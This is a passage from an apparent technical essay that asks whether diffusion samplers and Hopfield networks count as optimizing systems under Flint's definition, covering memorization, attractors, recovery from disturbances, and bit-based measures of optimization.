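| Memorized | Yes | Usually | Largest with little data, then shrinking | Sharp well |
| Spurious | No | Yes | Substantial | Sharp well |
| Generalized | No | No | Almost zero | Flat in more directions |

Pham also examined a few images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. One prompt produced a copy of a training image from four different noise starts, and the energy around that image was sharply curved. Another prompt also gave a single image all four times, but its rug and curtains differed from those in the training image, and the energy around it was less curved. The energy was flattest around images that varied from run to run. Pham chose these examples by hand, so they show that a large model can have both kinds of attractor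 for some prompts, but not how common they are.

### Points on a circle

In two dimensions one can plot the whole landscape. Pham trained small networks on 2, 9 or 1,000 points drawn at random from a circle of radius 1.

With two training points, the energy minima were at those points, and the sampler reproduced them. With nine, some runs clustered at new points where the energy was lower than at the nearby training points. With 1,000, the outputs lay all around the circle, and the energy along it was nearly flat.

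The new attractors in the nine-point experiment came from the network's imperfect fit. The sampler ran until the noise level was about 0.003, while neighbouring training points were about 0.7 apart on average, so a perfect denoiser would have sent essentially every run to one of the nine points.

For infinitely many training points, Pham calculated the energy exactly. At distance R from the centre, it is

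E = R² + 1 − (1/β) log I₀(2βR),

where β is the sharpness, which grows as the noise falls, and I₀ is a standard function called a modified Bessel function. As β grows, E approaches (R − 1)². This is zero everywhere on the circle and positive everywhere else, and the angle does not appear in the formula. A state that starts off the circle moves towards it, but nothing then draws the state to any particular point on the circle. The attractor is the circle as a whole.

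### Training time

Whether a model memorizes depends on more than the number of training images. Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of celebrities' faces and tested them repeatedly during training. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

In a network with four million parameters, the FID reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of training images. The model began to copy training images after about 300 steps per image in the training set. With 1,024 images, that is about 300,000 steps, so the model made good new faces for about 200,000 steps before copying began. The same rule gives nearly 10 million steps for 32,768 images. With about 330 images, the two times coincide, so there is no such period.

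Bonnaire and colleagues found that diffusion models began memorizing later when the training set was larger, even though every training step used all the images. After a given number of steps, each image had appeared equally often whatever the size of the set, so the delay did not come from seeing each image less often.

Their explanation is that the perfect score has a smooth part, which is nearly the same for any large sample of faces, and a jagged part, which depends on the individual images. Networks learn smooth functions faster than jagged ones. Bonnaire and colleagues made this precise for a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. The training error then splits into independent components, each shrinking at its own constant rate, which fall into a fast group and a slow group. If the network has many more parameters than training images, and many more images than dimensions,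 the error in the smooth part belongs to the fast group and shrinks in a time that doesn't depend on the number of images n. The slow group corresponds to the details of the training set, which the network learns in a time proportional to n.

Training can also continue indefinitely without memorization if the training set is large enough relative to the network, because the network then lacks the capacity to represent the perfect denoiser.

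Marion and Wu confirmed the proportional rule on CIFAR-10 with 2,048 to 16,384 images. They also found that larger networks memorized sooner, but their best images before that point were better. Doubling the number of images per step halved the number of steps before memorization. This seems to conflict with the test in which every step used every image, because if the proportional rule and this halving both held there, the number of steps would not depend on the size of the training set. Both results could hold if the effect of batch size levels off for large batches, since Marion and Wu used at most 128 images per step.

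They also found that a lower training loss does not guarantee a better target set. In a run with 2,048 images, the distance between the distributions of generated and real images fell, rose and fell again during training, whether the real images were training images or unseen ones. They have no explanation for this pattern, which did not occur in similar experiments on ImageNet.

Pham trained every CIFAR-10 model for the same 500,000 steps. Given the results on training time, the transition from memorized to generalized images would probably have happened at a larger number of training images if training had been longer. Pham's experiments with network width allow a rough check. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the time to memorization is proportional to the number of images divided by the width of the network, so for a fixed number of steps, doubling the width should double the number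 of images at which the transition happens. When Pham doubled the width, the peak in spurious images moved from 2,568 to 5,862 images for CIFAR-10, a factor of 2.3, but only from 4,862 to 6,086 for the church photographs.

### New images from local patches

These experiments show when a model produces new images but do not predict which ones. Kamb and Ganguli predicted the new images produced by convolutional networks, which compute their output by applying the same small filters all over the image.

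This design limits the denoiser in two ways. Each output pixel depends only on the patch of the image around it, which is called locality. The network also treats a patch the same way wherever it appears, so if the input image shifts, the output shifts with it. This is called translation symmetry, or equivariance.

The best denoiser under both limits is again an average, taken over all the clean values that fit what the network can see. For pixel i, the network sees only the noisy patch around it, which we can write as x[i]. The patch could have come from anywhere in any training image, so the best estimate is

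Dᵢ = Σ q₀ · softmax(−|x[i] − q|² / 2σ²), summed over all patches q in the training images,

where q₀ is the pixel at the centre of q. This is the perfect denoiser's formula with patches in place of whole images, and each pixel has its own set of weights. Distant pixels can therefore settle on patches from different training images.

With translation symmetry but no locality, the sampler can only produce shifted copies of training images. With locality but no translation symmetry, it can combine patches from different images, but each patch must stay in its original position. With both, it can place any patch anywhere. Kamb and Ganguli call the results patch mosaics and prove that, if the sampler converges, each pixel equals the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

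Their simplest example has only two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. With white as +1 and black as −1, a patch with five white pixels and four black ones is at a squared distance of 16 from the white patch and 20 from the black patch. At σ = 0.5, the softmax gives white a weight of 0.9997, so the centre pixel moves towards white. A finished image is therefore any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the 3 × 3 patch around it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy this rule. A 32 × 32 image whose opposite edges join has about 4.9 million such patterns, whereas the perfect denoiser would produce only the two training images.

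To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli ran their formula and the trained networks from the same starting noise and compared the final images pixel by pixel, using datasets of digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and faces. For the best-matching network on each dataset, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The formula requires no training, but it has one adjustable quantity, the patch size at each noise level, which they fitted to the trained networks. The patches were large at the start of the run and less than about 5 pixels wide near the end.

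Small patches late in the run also explain why the clothing models sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves. At that stage, the pixels in one part of a garment change without any information about how many legs have formed elsewhere. The formula predicted these errors in the same images. Pham suggests that spurious attractors could also form through the mixing of patches, and the shirt with one sleeve fits this idea.

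The theory is less accurate for networks with attention layers, which let every pixel use information from the whole image. On CIFAR-10, the theory's predictions for such a network had a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the perfect denoiser's. The network often seemed to turn the mosaic into a coherent object. Locality doesn't always prevent copying. Bonnaire and colleagues used a U-Net, a convolutional network that combines several image scales, and it memorized training images when training continued. Marion and Wu consider the interaction between architecture and training time poorly understood.

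### A target that nobody specified

The target set of a diffusion model depends on the training data, the architecture and the training time. In the experiments on faces, with the same network, sampler and 1,024 training photographs, the model generated new faces after 200,000 training steps and a growing share of copies of the photographs after 300,000.

When a model generalizes, the target set behaves like a continuous region. Outputs don't recur, individual images have almost no basin, and the energy is flat in many directions. Kamb and Ganguli's theory differs slightly from the circle experiment here. Every pixel of a perfect mosaic is copied from a training image, so the number of mosaics is finite, though far too large to list. But trained networks follow the formula only approximately, and Pham's curvature measurements are more consistent with a continuous region. The difference matters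 little for Flint's definition, which requires only that the target set be much smaller than the basin.

More importantly, nobody specified this set. In the √2 program, the programmer writes the equation that the answer must satisfy. In a Hopfield network, an engineer picks the patterns, and the storage rule makes them attractors as long as there are not too many. The developers of a diffusion model choose the data, the network and when to stop training, then look at the outputs. The only target they write down mathematically is the training loss, and a model that fully minimized it would reproduce the training images, which they do not want. The trained sampler instead converges to a set that includes images of three-legged trousers. The developers selected a model whose outputs they liked, without choosing its target set.

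Nobody chose the sampler's target set. This does not disqualify the sampler under Flint's definition, since nobody chose the target of a growing tree either, but it makes the target set harder to state. If we define it as whatever the trained model produces, the sampler converges to it by definition, just as every Hopfield network with symmetric weights reaches some local minimum. We need a description that doesn't depend on the model, such as the data manifold. The sampler can then miss its target, for example by generating an image of trousers with three legs.

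## Whether a diffusion sampler recovers when disturbed

An undisturbed diffusion sampler usually reaches the data manifold. Flint's definition of optimization also requires it to get there after someone interferes with the run, for example by changing the image halfway through.

### The step counter

*The ground of optimization* says that the √2 program will recover from a disturbance if it is "given time to fully converge". A diffusion sampler has a fixed number of steps, and its step counter determines the noise level that the network receives.

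Suppose the sampler has the exact score and takes tiny steps. The data have a standard deviation of 1 along one direction and only 0.01 along another, so a large move along the second direction leaves the data manifold. Partway through sampling, we push the state along one of these directions. The table gives the average share of the push that is left in the output after the remaining steps.

| Noise level at the push | Along the data, deterministic | Along the data, stochastic | Off the data, deterministic | Off the data, stochastic |
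|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 71% | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 96% | 92% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 71% | 50% |

A late push along the data manifold remains almost completely, but a modest one only changes which realistic image the run produces. A push off the manifold nearly vanishes unless it comes when the noise level has fallen to about the manifold's thickness. Nothing corrects a push made after the last step. A trained network may recover less well than this table indicates, because a large late push gives it an image with far more noise than its training images had at that noise level.

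Flint takes the state to be that of the whole computer, including the counter. Suppose someone changes the counter from noise level 10 to noise level 1 while the image still contains level-10 noise. Along the wide direction, a typical state of 10 then ends at about 7 with the deterministic sampler and about 5 with the stochastic one, both far outside the data. If someone instead changes the counter from 1 to 10, the stochastic sampler still returns a typical data value because it adds fresh noise, but the deterministic sampler shrinks a typical state of 1.4 to 0.14, which is too close to the average.

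In Flint's terms, the counter belongs to the part of the system that optimizes, where he expects small changes to do great damage. The √2 program is vulnerable in the same way, since its estimate diverges if the step size is changed from 0.001 to 1. The counter therefore doesn't disqualify the sampler as an optimizing system, but it limits the disturbances from which the sampler can recover. Giving a disturbed run more time requires adding noise to the image and turning the counter back to the matching noise level.

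### Errors that build up during a run

Some disturbances come from the sampler itself. The network's estimates are slightly wrong and the steps are finite, so each step leaves the state a little away from where a perfect sampler would put it.

According to *Adaptive Stochastic Coefficients for Accelerating Diffusion Sampling* (2025), a deterministic sampler carries any such discrepancy directly into the next step because it has no randomness to dissipate it. *Convergence of Deterministic and Stochastic Diffusion-Model Samplers* (2025) seems to disagree, since it proves that earlier errors shrink in both kinds of sampler. The stochastic sampler's shrinking factor is the square of the deterministic sampler's, so if the deterministic sampler reduces an error to a tenth, the stochastic sampler reduces the same error to a hundredth.

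The two results are compatible if we compare each error with the spread of the states. At noise level 10, a push of 10 along the data is as large as a typical state. The deterministic sampler reduces it to a shift of 1, which is as large as a typical data value, so the relative error is unchanged. The stochastic sampler reduces the same push to a shift of 0.1.

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Restart Sampling for Improving Generative Processes*, explain the difference by comparing two runs, one from a state with accumulated errors and one from a correct state. A deterministic sampler is reversible, so the two runs can never meet. In a stochastic sampler, the random noise may bring both runs to the same state. From then on they can stay together, and the first run's errors are gone.

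Noise also increases the error a sampler makes at each step. In the bounds of Xu and colleagues, making the steps four times smaller cuts the total step-size error to a quarter for a deterministic sampler but only to a half for a stochastic one. Deterministic samplers therefore do better with few steps, as *On the Collapse Errors Induced by the Deterministic Sampler for Diffusion Models* (2025) also notes, and stochastic samplers do better with many.

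Xu and colleagues combined the two. Near the end of a deterministic run on small photographs, their sampler adds noise to raise the noise level from 0.05 to 0.3, resets the counter to match, denoises deterministically and repeats. It matched the image quality of the best earlier stochastic sampler in a tenth of the steps. Each repetition reduces the error left from earlier steps but adds some new error, so more repetitions eventually stop helping. *Solving Diffusion Inverse Problems with Restart Posterior Sampling* (2025) uses the same idea to restore damaged images.

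### Cycling with an exact sampler

These restarts can continue after the image is finished. Each cycle adds noise to a finished image up to a chosen level, denoises it completely with a stochastic sampler, and passes the result to the next cycle. Repeating the cycle without a time limit tests whether the sampler's outputs are stable.

Kang, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps*, prove what an exact sampler would do. Let P(x) be the probability of a real image x, let q(u|x) be the probability that noising turns x into the noisy image u, and let p(u) be the overall probability of u. An exact sampler returns each clean image x′ with the probability that u came from x′, which is q(u|x′)P(x′)/p(u). The probability of starting at x, passing through u and ending at x′ is therefore

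P(x) · q(u|x) · q(u|x′) · P(x′) / p(u).

Swapping x and x′ does not change this product, so runs go from x to x′ exactly as often as from x′ to x. If the starting images follow the data distribution, so do the images after any number of cycles.

A single run may still explore only part of the data. Suppose a language has two equally common sentences, AA and BB, and each cycle hides one letter and restores it. A run that starts at AA stays there, even though the sampler makes no mistakes. If each cycle hides both letters, the run can switch to BB. Kang and colleagues found the same effect in a larger artificial language for which they could compute the exact denoiser. When the grammar allowed few combinations of symbols, cycles that hid few symbols kept each run within a fragment of the language, and cycles that hid more let runs move between fragments.

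One run that stays at one image is therefore weak evidence of error. But if many runs from different images end at the same few images, the sampler isn't exact for the real distribution. Perfect memorization alone wouldn't explain this collapse, because runs would end at each training image in proportion to its number of copies in the training set. The network must favour some memorized images over others or have attractors that come from its own errors.

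Errors do build up in trained models. Kang and colleagues repeatedly hid tokens (words or pieces of words) in 128-token passages and had a text diffusion model restore them. After the model had restored about 300 tokens in total, the text quickly became nonsense.

### Ten thousand cycles in Stable Diffusion

Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, ran this procedure for 10,000 cycles on Stable Diffusion v1.4, without a prompt, and on a model trained on CIFAR-10. They set the strength of the disturbance by changing the share of the noise schedule that each cycle covered. For Stable Diffusion, they started from ten photographs, ten images generated by the model and ten samples of pure noise. They measured how similar each image was to the one from the previous cycle.

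| Share of the schedule per cycle | What Stable Diffusion produced in the long run |
|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | Nearly uniform colours or simple shapes, and occasionally a moving stripe pattern that repeats |
| Intermediate | Logos, placeholder images from shopping sites |
| About 70% to 86% | Product photographs and furnished rooms that last for hundreds to thousands of cycles, with jumps between them |
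| 100% | A nearly unrelated image after every cycle |

The weakest disturbances damaged the images most. Sharma and Martiniani compare the stripes to a known effect of repeatedly blurring and sharpening a picture. A weak cycle changes only local details, so small errors can accumulate over many cycles, none of them strong enough to rebuild the whole scene.

In one run at 86%, the image changed from cycle to cycle before settling into a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles. After a short transition, it changed to a room with a white couch, which lasted about as long. Each cycle destroyed almost the whole image, yet the layout of the room came back while details such as the pictures on the wall kept changing. Both rooms are templates that online shops use to display artwork, so the training set probably contained many copies of them.

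The same scenes appeared in runs from different kinds of starting state and at nearby strengths. All three kinds also gave nearly the same curve of similarity against strength. The stable images therefore depend much more on the trained model than on the starting state. However, the runs eventually left even the most stable rooms, and the experiment did not establish what share of starting states leads to each scene.

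The CIFAR-10 model behaved similarly. At a strength of 39%, a run settled on a car from the training set, later switched to its mirror image, and then left that too. The mirrored version probably exists because training also included flipped copies of the images.

Sharma and Martiniani also used prompts to steer Stable Diffusion to particular images, then removed the prompt and ran 1,000 more cycles at 78%, with five runs per prompt. Five of the prompts were linked to known memorized images. For two of these, four of the five runs kept the image to the end. One run did so for a third prompt, and none did for the other two. A guessed prompt for a famous album cover produced a rough version of the cover, never an exact match, and it dissolved faster than any of the memorized images. Memorized images are thus more stable than mere concepts, but many of them are not stable without their prompt.

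### Runs that start from training images

If a model's target set consists of its training images, a run that starts at one of them should stay there. In *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Verma, Dileep and colleagues tested this in October 2026 at several stages of training.

They first proved a bound for a perfect denoiser, which has memorized its whole training set. Let q be the variance of the noise that a cycle adds, and let dⱼ be the distance from training image i to another training image j. The probability that a cycle starting at image i ends at a different image is at most

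½ Σ exp(−dⱼ² / 8q), summed over all the other training images.

With 1,000 other images at distance 10 and q = 1, the bound is 0.2% per cycle, so at least 83% of runs stay at the image for 100 cycles. With q = 2 the bound is 97%, which guarantees almost nothing. Even with a perfect memory, a run therefore stays at its image only if the noise is small compared with the distances between images. In a simulation with 2,048 points in eight dimensions, 66% of runs returned to their point in all 500 cycles at a strength of 5%, and 10% did at a strength of 10%.

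Networks hold their training images only after long training. Verma and colleagues trained a network on 512 small photographs of faces and started runs near 20 of them, at a strength of 5%. The table gives the average distance from the photograph as a fraction of the distance to that photograph's nearest neighbour in the training set.

| Stage of training | Copies among ordinary outputs | Start | After 1 cycle | After 100 cycles |
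|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.7% | 0.20 | 0.31 | 1.47 |
| Late | 100% | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The late network moved the image closer to the photograph in one cycle and kept it there. With the early network, the image moved away and ended farther from the photograph than the nearest other training image is.

Larger training sets gave similar results. With 4,096 faces or 8,192 CIFAR-10 images, every run started at a training image, and the share of runs at any training image dropped sharply under cycling. At the earliest training stage tested, that share stayed near zero. Later in training, more runs stayed at a training image or returned to one, though not always the one they started from, and only some training images became attractors.

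Ordinary sampling can miss attractors. At one stage of training on the faces, only 0.1% of ordinary outputs were copies, but 500 cycles at a strength of 10% raised the share above 30%.

A run of a model that generalizes fails if it stops producing realistic images, but not if it merely leaves a particular training image, since even an exact sampler would move from one face to another. Such failures were common in the CIFAR-10 model. At the stage with the best image quality before overfitting, weak cycling at 5% sent 51% of runs to stable images that matched no training image, such as stripes and nearly uniform colours. That share fell to 16% and then 1% as training continued and the network memorized more. At the same early stage, cycles of 10% sent 2.5% of runs to such images, and cycles of 20% or 30% sent none.

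These false attractors resemble the oversaturated images that long runs of some energy-based models produce. Ordinary sampling does not reveal either. Some of the later false attractors contained recognizable objects, so they are closer to the spurious images that Pham found.

### Memorization basins under bounded pushes

Cycling applies random disturbances, but a stricter test uses the most damaging disturbance of a given size. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues, November 2026) uses this test to define memorization basins for a deterministic sampler. The basin at a given step is the set of states from which the sampler always ends in a memorized output, even if it is pushed by up to δ after each remaining step.

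Therefore, no allowed push can take a run out of the basin. If a later state had an escape, the pushes that led to that state, followed by the pushes of the escape, would be an escape from the earlier state. A larger bound permits more pushes, so the basin shrinks or stays the same.

Jaziri and colleagues tested the idea on a model trained on 4,096 small greyscale faces, using 5,000 runs that would have ended in a copy of a training image if undisturbed. At each step they measured how strongly the network's output responds to small changes of the image in different directions. In memorized runs, one direction suddenly dominates the response, and they suspected that the run enters the basin around this point. They then searched for changes to the image that would make the run end in something other than a copy. The average change per pixel was 0.003 or less, on a scale where 0 is black and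 1 is white.

| Start of the pushes | Runs that escaped with optimized pushes |
|---|---|
| 10 steps before the transition | 96% |
| At the transition | 54% |
| 10 steps after the transition | 7% |

Larger pushes remained effective for longer, as the definition implies. In more than 97% of cases, two methods of searching for pushes agreed on whether a run could escape. Random pushes of the same size almost never caused an escape, even before the transition, so tests with random noise can make an attractor look much more robust than it is.

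A state is outside the basin if the search finds an escape, but it may still be outside if the search finds none, because a better search might find one. The 7% is therefore a lower limit on the share of runs that could still escape after the transition.

Jaziri and colleagues also found that much larger changes along the dominant direction prevent most copying. Starting at step 60 of about 100, they reversed the part of each update along this direction and left the rest unchanged. The share of outputs that were copies fell from 51.6% to 7.6%.

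### Comparison with Flint's definition

A memorization basin meets some of Flint's clauses more strictly than he requires and does not address others.

| Flint's definition | Memorization basin |
|---|---|
| The system tends to move towards a target set | Every allowed run must end in the set of memorized outputs |
| It does so from any state in a larger set | Each step has its own basin, which need not be large |
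| It does so despite perturbations | It covers the worst pushes up to a fixed size at every remaining step, but only pushes to the image |
| The target set stays the same | A push may replace one memorized image with another |

Flint's definition requires only a tendency, so a few escapes would not disqualify a system, whereas Jaziri and colleagues require a guarantee. Their perturbations also continue until the end of the run, so Flint's clause about perturbations is not redundant here.

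The clause about a larger set is the hardest for memorized images to satisfy. Ten steps before the transition, optimized pushes could divert nearly every run, so the guaranteed basin contains few of the states from early in the run, when the image is still mostly noise. Results are better with random noise. In Stable Diffusion, the same rooms attracted runs from photographs, generated images and pure noise, and held them through thousands of severe disturbances. These few scenes pass Flint's test if the perturbations are random and the system includes the cycling loop, although the runs eventually leave. Most training images of a model that generalizes fail the test, because runs that start exactly at them drift away.

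The sampler is better at returning to the data manifold when it is pushed during an ordinary run. When Jaziri and colleagues used optimized pushes to divert a run from a memorized face, the sampler usually produced a different image that still passed a separate check of image quality. In the simple case of two directions, the sampler also corrects a push off the data unless it comes very late in the run.

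However, a sampler can fail to recover from repeated weak disturbances. Weak cycling drove Stable Diffusion to featureless images, and did the same to half the runs of the CIFAR-10 model at its best stage of training. The data manifold is therefore a target set for a single run with enough steps left, but not under an indefinite series of small disturbances.

The sampler therefore converges robustly to both kinds of target set, but under different disturbances. It keeps returning to a few memorized images through thousands of cycles of strong random noise, and it returns to the data manifold when pushed within a single run. A realistic memorized image also lies on the data manifold, so a run that is pushed away from a memorized face to a new one misses the memorized images but still reaches the manifold.

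## Measuring how much a system narrows its states

Flint requires the target set to be small relative to the basin of attraction but gives no way of putting a number on this. If a system has finitely many states, the natural measure is

bits = log₂(|B| / |T|),

where |B| is the number of states in the basin and |T| the number in the target set. Halving the target set adds one bit. The capped bottle scores zero, because its basin and target set are the same.

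### Yudkowsky's measure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed a similar measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). An agent's optimization power in bits is log₂(N/k), where N is the number of possible outcomes and k is the number the agent considers at least as good as the one that occurred. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), the second-best of eight outcomes scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits.

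If the outcomes are not equally likely, the fraction becomes the probability of doing at least this well by default. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Alex Altair, 2023) ranks the outcomes of three coin flips by the number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits, but two heads score 1 bit, because half of all outcomes have at least two heads.

Altair also argues that the ranking need not be anyone's preference. For a probe that rolls into a crater, the ranking can be by height, with lower places counting as better. The states of a Hopfield network can likewise be ranked by energy.

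Yudkowsky's measure equals the ratio above when the ranking has only two levels, inside and outside the target set, and the basin is the whole state space. However, his measure scores a single outcome, while Flint's definition concerns what happens from many starting states. Someone who guesses a 20-bit password on the first attempt scores 20 bits, and so does a program that finds it every time.

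### Six bits or eight

The eight-neuron network has 256 states and four fixed points. The score depends on the target set and on which starts one counts.

| Target set | Starts counted | Runs that reach the target | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four fixed points | All 256 | All | 6 |
| Pattern A | All 256 | A quarter | 8 |
| Pattern A | The 25 that always lead to A | All | 4.6 |

The figure of 8 bits is misleading because only a quarter of the runs end in pattern A. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) accounts for the success rate by starting from how much a system raises the probability of a rare set of valid outcomes above a passive baseline. If the baseline is a random state, pattern A has a probability of 1/256, and the network raises it to 1/4, a factor of 64, or 6 bits. For all four fixed points together, the probability rises from 4/256 to 1, which is also a factor of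 64.

Altair's version can also score a single run, as the last state's score minus the first state's. Pattern A with one flipped neuron has an energy of −12. Since 36 of the 256 states have that energy or less, it scores 2.8 bits. Pattern A itself scores 6 bits, so a run that repairs the flipped neuron scores 3.2 bits.

### A thousand neurons

Suppose a network of 1,000 neurons stores ten random patterns. If every run ended in one of them, the network would narrow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states to ten and score 996.7 bits.

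Some runs end in spurious attractors, so we can add these to the target set. Adding the negatives of the patterns doubles the set's size and lowers the score by one bit. Adding the 960 mixtures of three patterns (120 choices of three patterns from the ten, each with eight combinations of signs) lowers it to 990.1. If we include equal mixtures of any odd number of patterns, the set grows to about 30,000 states and the score is still 985.

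Leaving the spurious attractors out of the target set also makes little difference. If half of all runs end in them, the probability of reaching a stored pattern is halved, which lowers the score by one bit. If only one run in a thousand reached a pattern, the score would fall by ten bits, to about 987.

The score is therefore a poor guide to whether the memory works. Physicists have calculated that a 1,000-neuron network with random symmetric weights, which stores nothing, has about 2²⁸⁷ local minima. It would still score about 713 bits for reaching any of them.

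The required accuracy has a much larger effect. If a run counts as successful with up to 2% of its neurons wrong, each pattern becomes a set of about 2¹³⁸ acceptable states. This reduces the measured narrowing by 138 bits, compared with about 12 for all the spurious attractors counted above.

### Padding, clearing and cooling

Readers of Flint's essay pointed out that a high degree of narrowing can be trivial. For example, one can add a million two-valued variables to the eight-neuron network, with a rule that sets them all to zero at every step. The basin grows by a factor of 2^1,000,000 while the target set still has four members, so the score rises from 6 to 1,000,006 bits, although the neurons behave as before.

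Useful computation can also score less than trivial computation. Flint's √2 program accepts estimates between 0 and 15 and stops within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the answer, a narrowing of about 33 bits. A loop that repeatedly sets a 64-bit number to zero scores 64 bits, and one that clears a gigabyte of memory scores 8 billion. Such a loop also recovers from disturbances, because its next pass clears anything written to the memory.

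The third example is a metal bar that is hot at one end. Its temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern, and does so again if someone heats one spot. Suppose we divide the bar into 100 segments and record the temperature of each on a scale of 1,000 levels. There are 10³⁰⁰ possible states, and only 1,000 of them have the same temperature everywhere. The bar therefore scores about 987 bits, nearly as much as the network with ten stored patterns.

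### Five repairs

**Fixing the state space.** *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) addresses a similar problem with empowerment, a measure of how many distinguishable future states an agent's actions can bring about. An agent that can choose among N equally likely states has log₂ N bits of empowerment, so its empowerment depends on how finely researchers distinguish states. The paper requires them to report this resolution and use the same one for every system they compare. The same rule would prevent researchers from adding dummy variables to only one system. It doesn't solve the problem of memory clearing, because a loop that clears 1,000 bits still scores 1,000, which is higher than the score of a Hopfield network of the same size.

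One could choose the simplest state space by keeping only the variables needed to predict the system's behaviour. This removes the dummy variables, because nothing depends on them. But programs often reuse the memory they clear, so this rule would keep that memory. People who describe systems in different languages may also disagree about which description is simplest.

**Comparing with a default.** The bar scores zero if the default is what heat does by itself. But a ball in a valley also scores zero if the default includes gravity, and Flint counts the ball as a weak optimizing system. A Hopfield network scores nearly 1,000 bits if the default is a network without connections, whose neurons never change, and zero if the default is the network's own dynamics. Altair accepts this dependence and says that the more one assumes about a system, the less surprising its outcome will be. A commenter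 on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default is essentially the whole problem.

Scoring a target by how few other systems converge to it would not reliably measure problem-solving ability. Many programs fill memory with zeros and almost none overwrite it with one particular random string, so a program that always writes that string would score higher than one that clears memory, even though it is no better at solving problems.

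**Asking whether the target shortens the description.** Yudkowsky considers 30 coin flips that give a random-looking string, which someone could claim a mind had wanted all along. The string is one of 2³⁰, so it scores 30 bits, but naming it as the target also takes 30 bits, and the claim explains nothing. He therefore requires that the supposed goal shorten the total description of events. The network with ten patterns meets this requirement after eleven runs that end in one of the patterns. Listing the patterns takes 10,000 bits, and each of these runs saves 996.7 bits.

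Clearing a memory would pass even more easily, because "all zeros" is a very short target. Yudkowsky excludes this case with a second condition, that no simpler description works without a goal. If a coin always lands heads, we can just say so, without adding that the coin wants to land heads. He thinks talk of optimization is useful when we can predict a narrow outcome but not the steps that lead there. This is true of a Hopfield network with a random update order but not of a loop that clears memory. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the condition depends on the observer, since someone who could calculate every update would have no use for the goal.

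Of these repairs, only Yudkowsky's pair of conditions handles padding, clearing and cooling without excluding the memory network, but it does so by giving up a measure that is the same for everyone. Bits are still useful for comparing runs of one system if the state space, target set and accuracy are fixed in advance.

### Samplers in which no two runs merge

Hopfield updates merge different starting states. When a run of the eight-neuron network ends in pattern A, we can't tell from the final state whether it started in A or one neuron flip away from it. An exact deterministic diffusion sampler is reversible, so it never merges two runs at any noise level above zero.

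With one training image, the difference between two runs shrinks in proportion to the noise level. Two starts that differ by 10 at noise level 10 still differ by 0.01 at noise level 0.01. The end state still contains the information about the starting noise, in later decimal places. Each start leads to a different end state, so counting states shows no narrowing. The natural replacement is to compare volumes.

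In the earlier example, the data has a standard deviation of 1 along one direction and 0.01 along another. At noise level 10, the states have a spread of about 10 in both directions. By the end of the run, the first spread has shrunk by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 1,000. The area therefore shrinks by a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 bits, and about 10 of those bits come from the second direction, which points off the data. The stochastic sampler gets the same score because its states have the same distribution.

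For images, this measure depends mostly on the assumed thickness of the data manifold. If small photographs, with 3,072 numbers each, have a spread of 1 along 100 directions and 0.01 along all the others, the volume shrinks by about 30,000 bits. Halving the assumed thickness adds 2,972 bits, and assuming no thickness makes the measure infinite.

Distance to the manifold, which Permenter and Yuan use to interpret sampling as descent, stays finite in that case. If a run reduces the distance by a factor of 1,000, we can report that factor for any number of dimensions. However, distance doesn't measure narrowing along the manifold. A sampler that turned all noise into the same face would score as well as one that produced every possible face, so we have to report both distance and variety for a full account.

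Sampling software also rounds colour values. Storing each one in 8 bits instead of 32 can discard up to 24 bits per value, or 73,728 bits for a small photograph. This loss is more than twice the shrinkage in the example, and it doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

### Where the lost information goes

The laws of motion for individual particles are reversible, so a closed system never merges two exact states, or microstates. If every microstate in the basin ends up in the target set, the target set must contain at least as many microstates as the basin. No closed system can therefore literally satisfy Flint's requirement that the target set be smaller than the basin.

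The requirement makes sense only for a coarser description of a system or for part of one. When the √2 program finishes, the memory cells that hold the answer are narrowly constrained, and the computer's other atoms can be in far more arrangements than before. Likewise, as the temperatures of the metal bar's segments become uniform, the motion of its atoms becomes more disordered.

Flint's idea of judging a system only up to a fixed time does not help here, because the counting argument applies at every moment. *The ground of optimization* also suggests assuming a power source outside the system, but this helps only if the system can also release heat to its surroundings, in which case it is no longer closed.

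Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch that will either save or destroy the world. Forcing the switch from an unknown position into the right one removes one bit of uncertainty about it, but that uncertainty has to move somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat. People care about the switch and not about the photon, so the world is now in better order by their preferences. He adds that optimization would be impossible for someone who cared equally about every detail of the universe.

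In *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (December 2025), Daniel C, a LessWrong writer who works with the researcher Aram Ebtekar, describes three ways to offset such a reduction. Dehghani's network, in which 112 of 400 neurons had the wrong value, can illustrate all three. Specifying which 112 were wrong takes about 338 bits, and a successful repair removes this information from the neurons.

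The first way is waste heat. An ordinary computer overwrites the wrong values and keeps no record of them, so the 338 bits end up as heat in its surroundings. At room temperature, this releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, or 10⁻¹⁸ joules for the whole repair. Real chips use far more.

The second is measurement. A device could compare the neurons with a clean copy of the pattern, record which ones were wrong, and then flip them. This corrects the neurons but adds 338 bits to the device's memory. Daniel C's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper between two halves of a gas-filled room who lets particles through in only one direction. The gas ends up on one side, but looking at it doesn't reveal which particles began there. Since the process must be reversible in principle, the demon's memory has to contain that record, and it eventually fills up.

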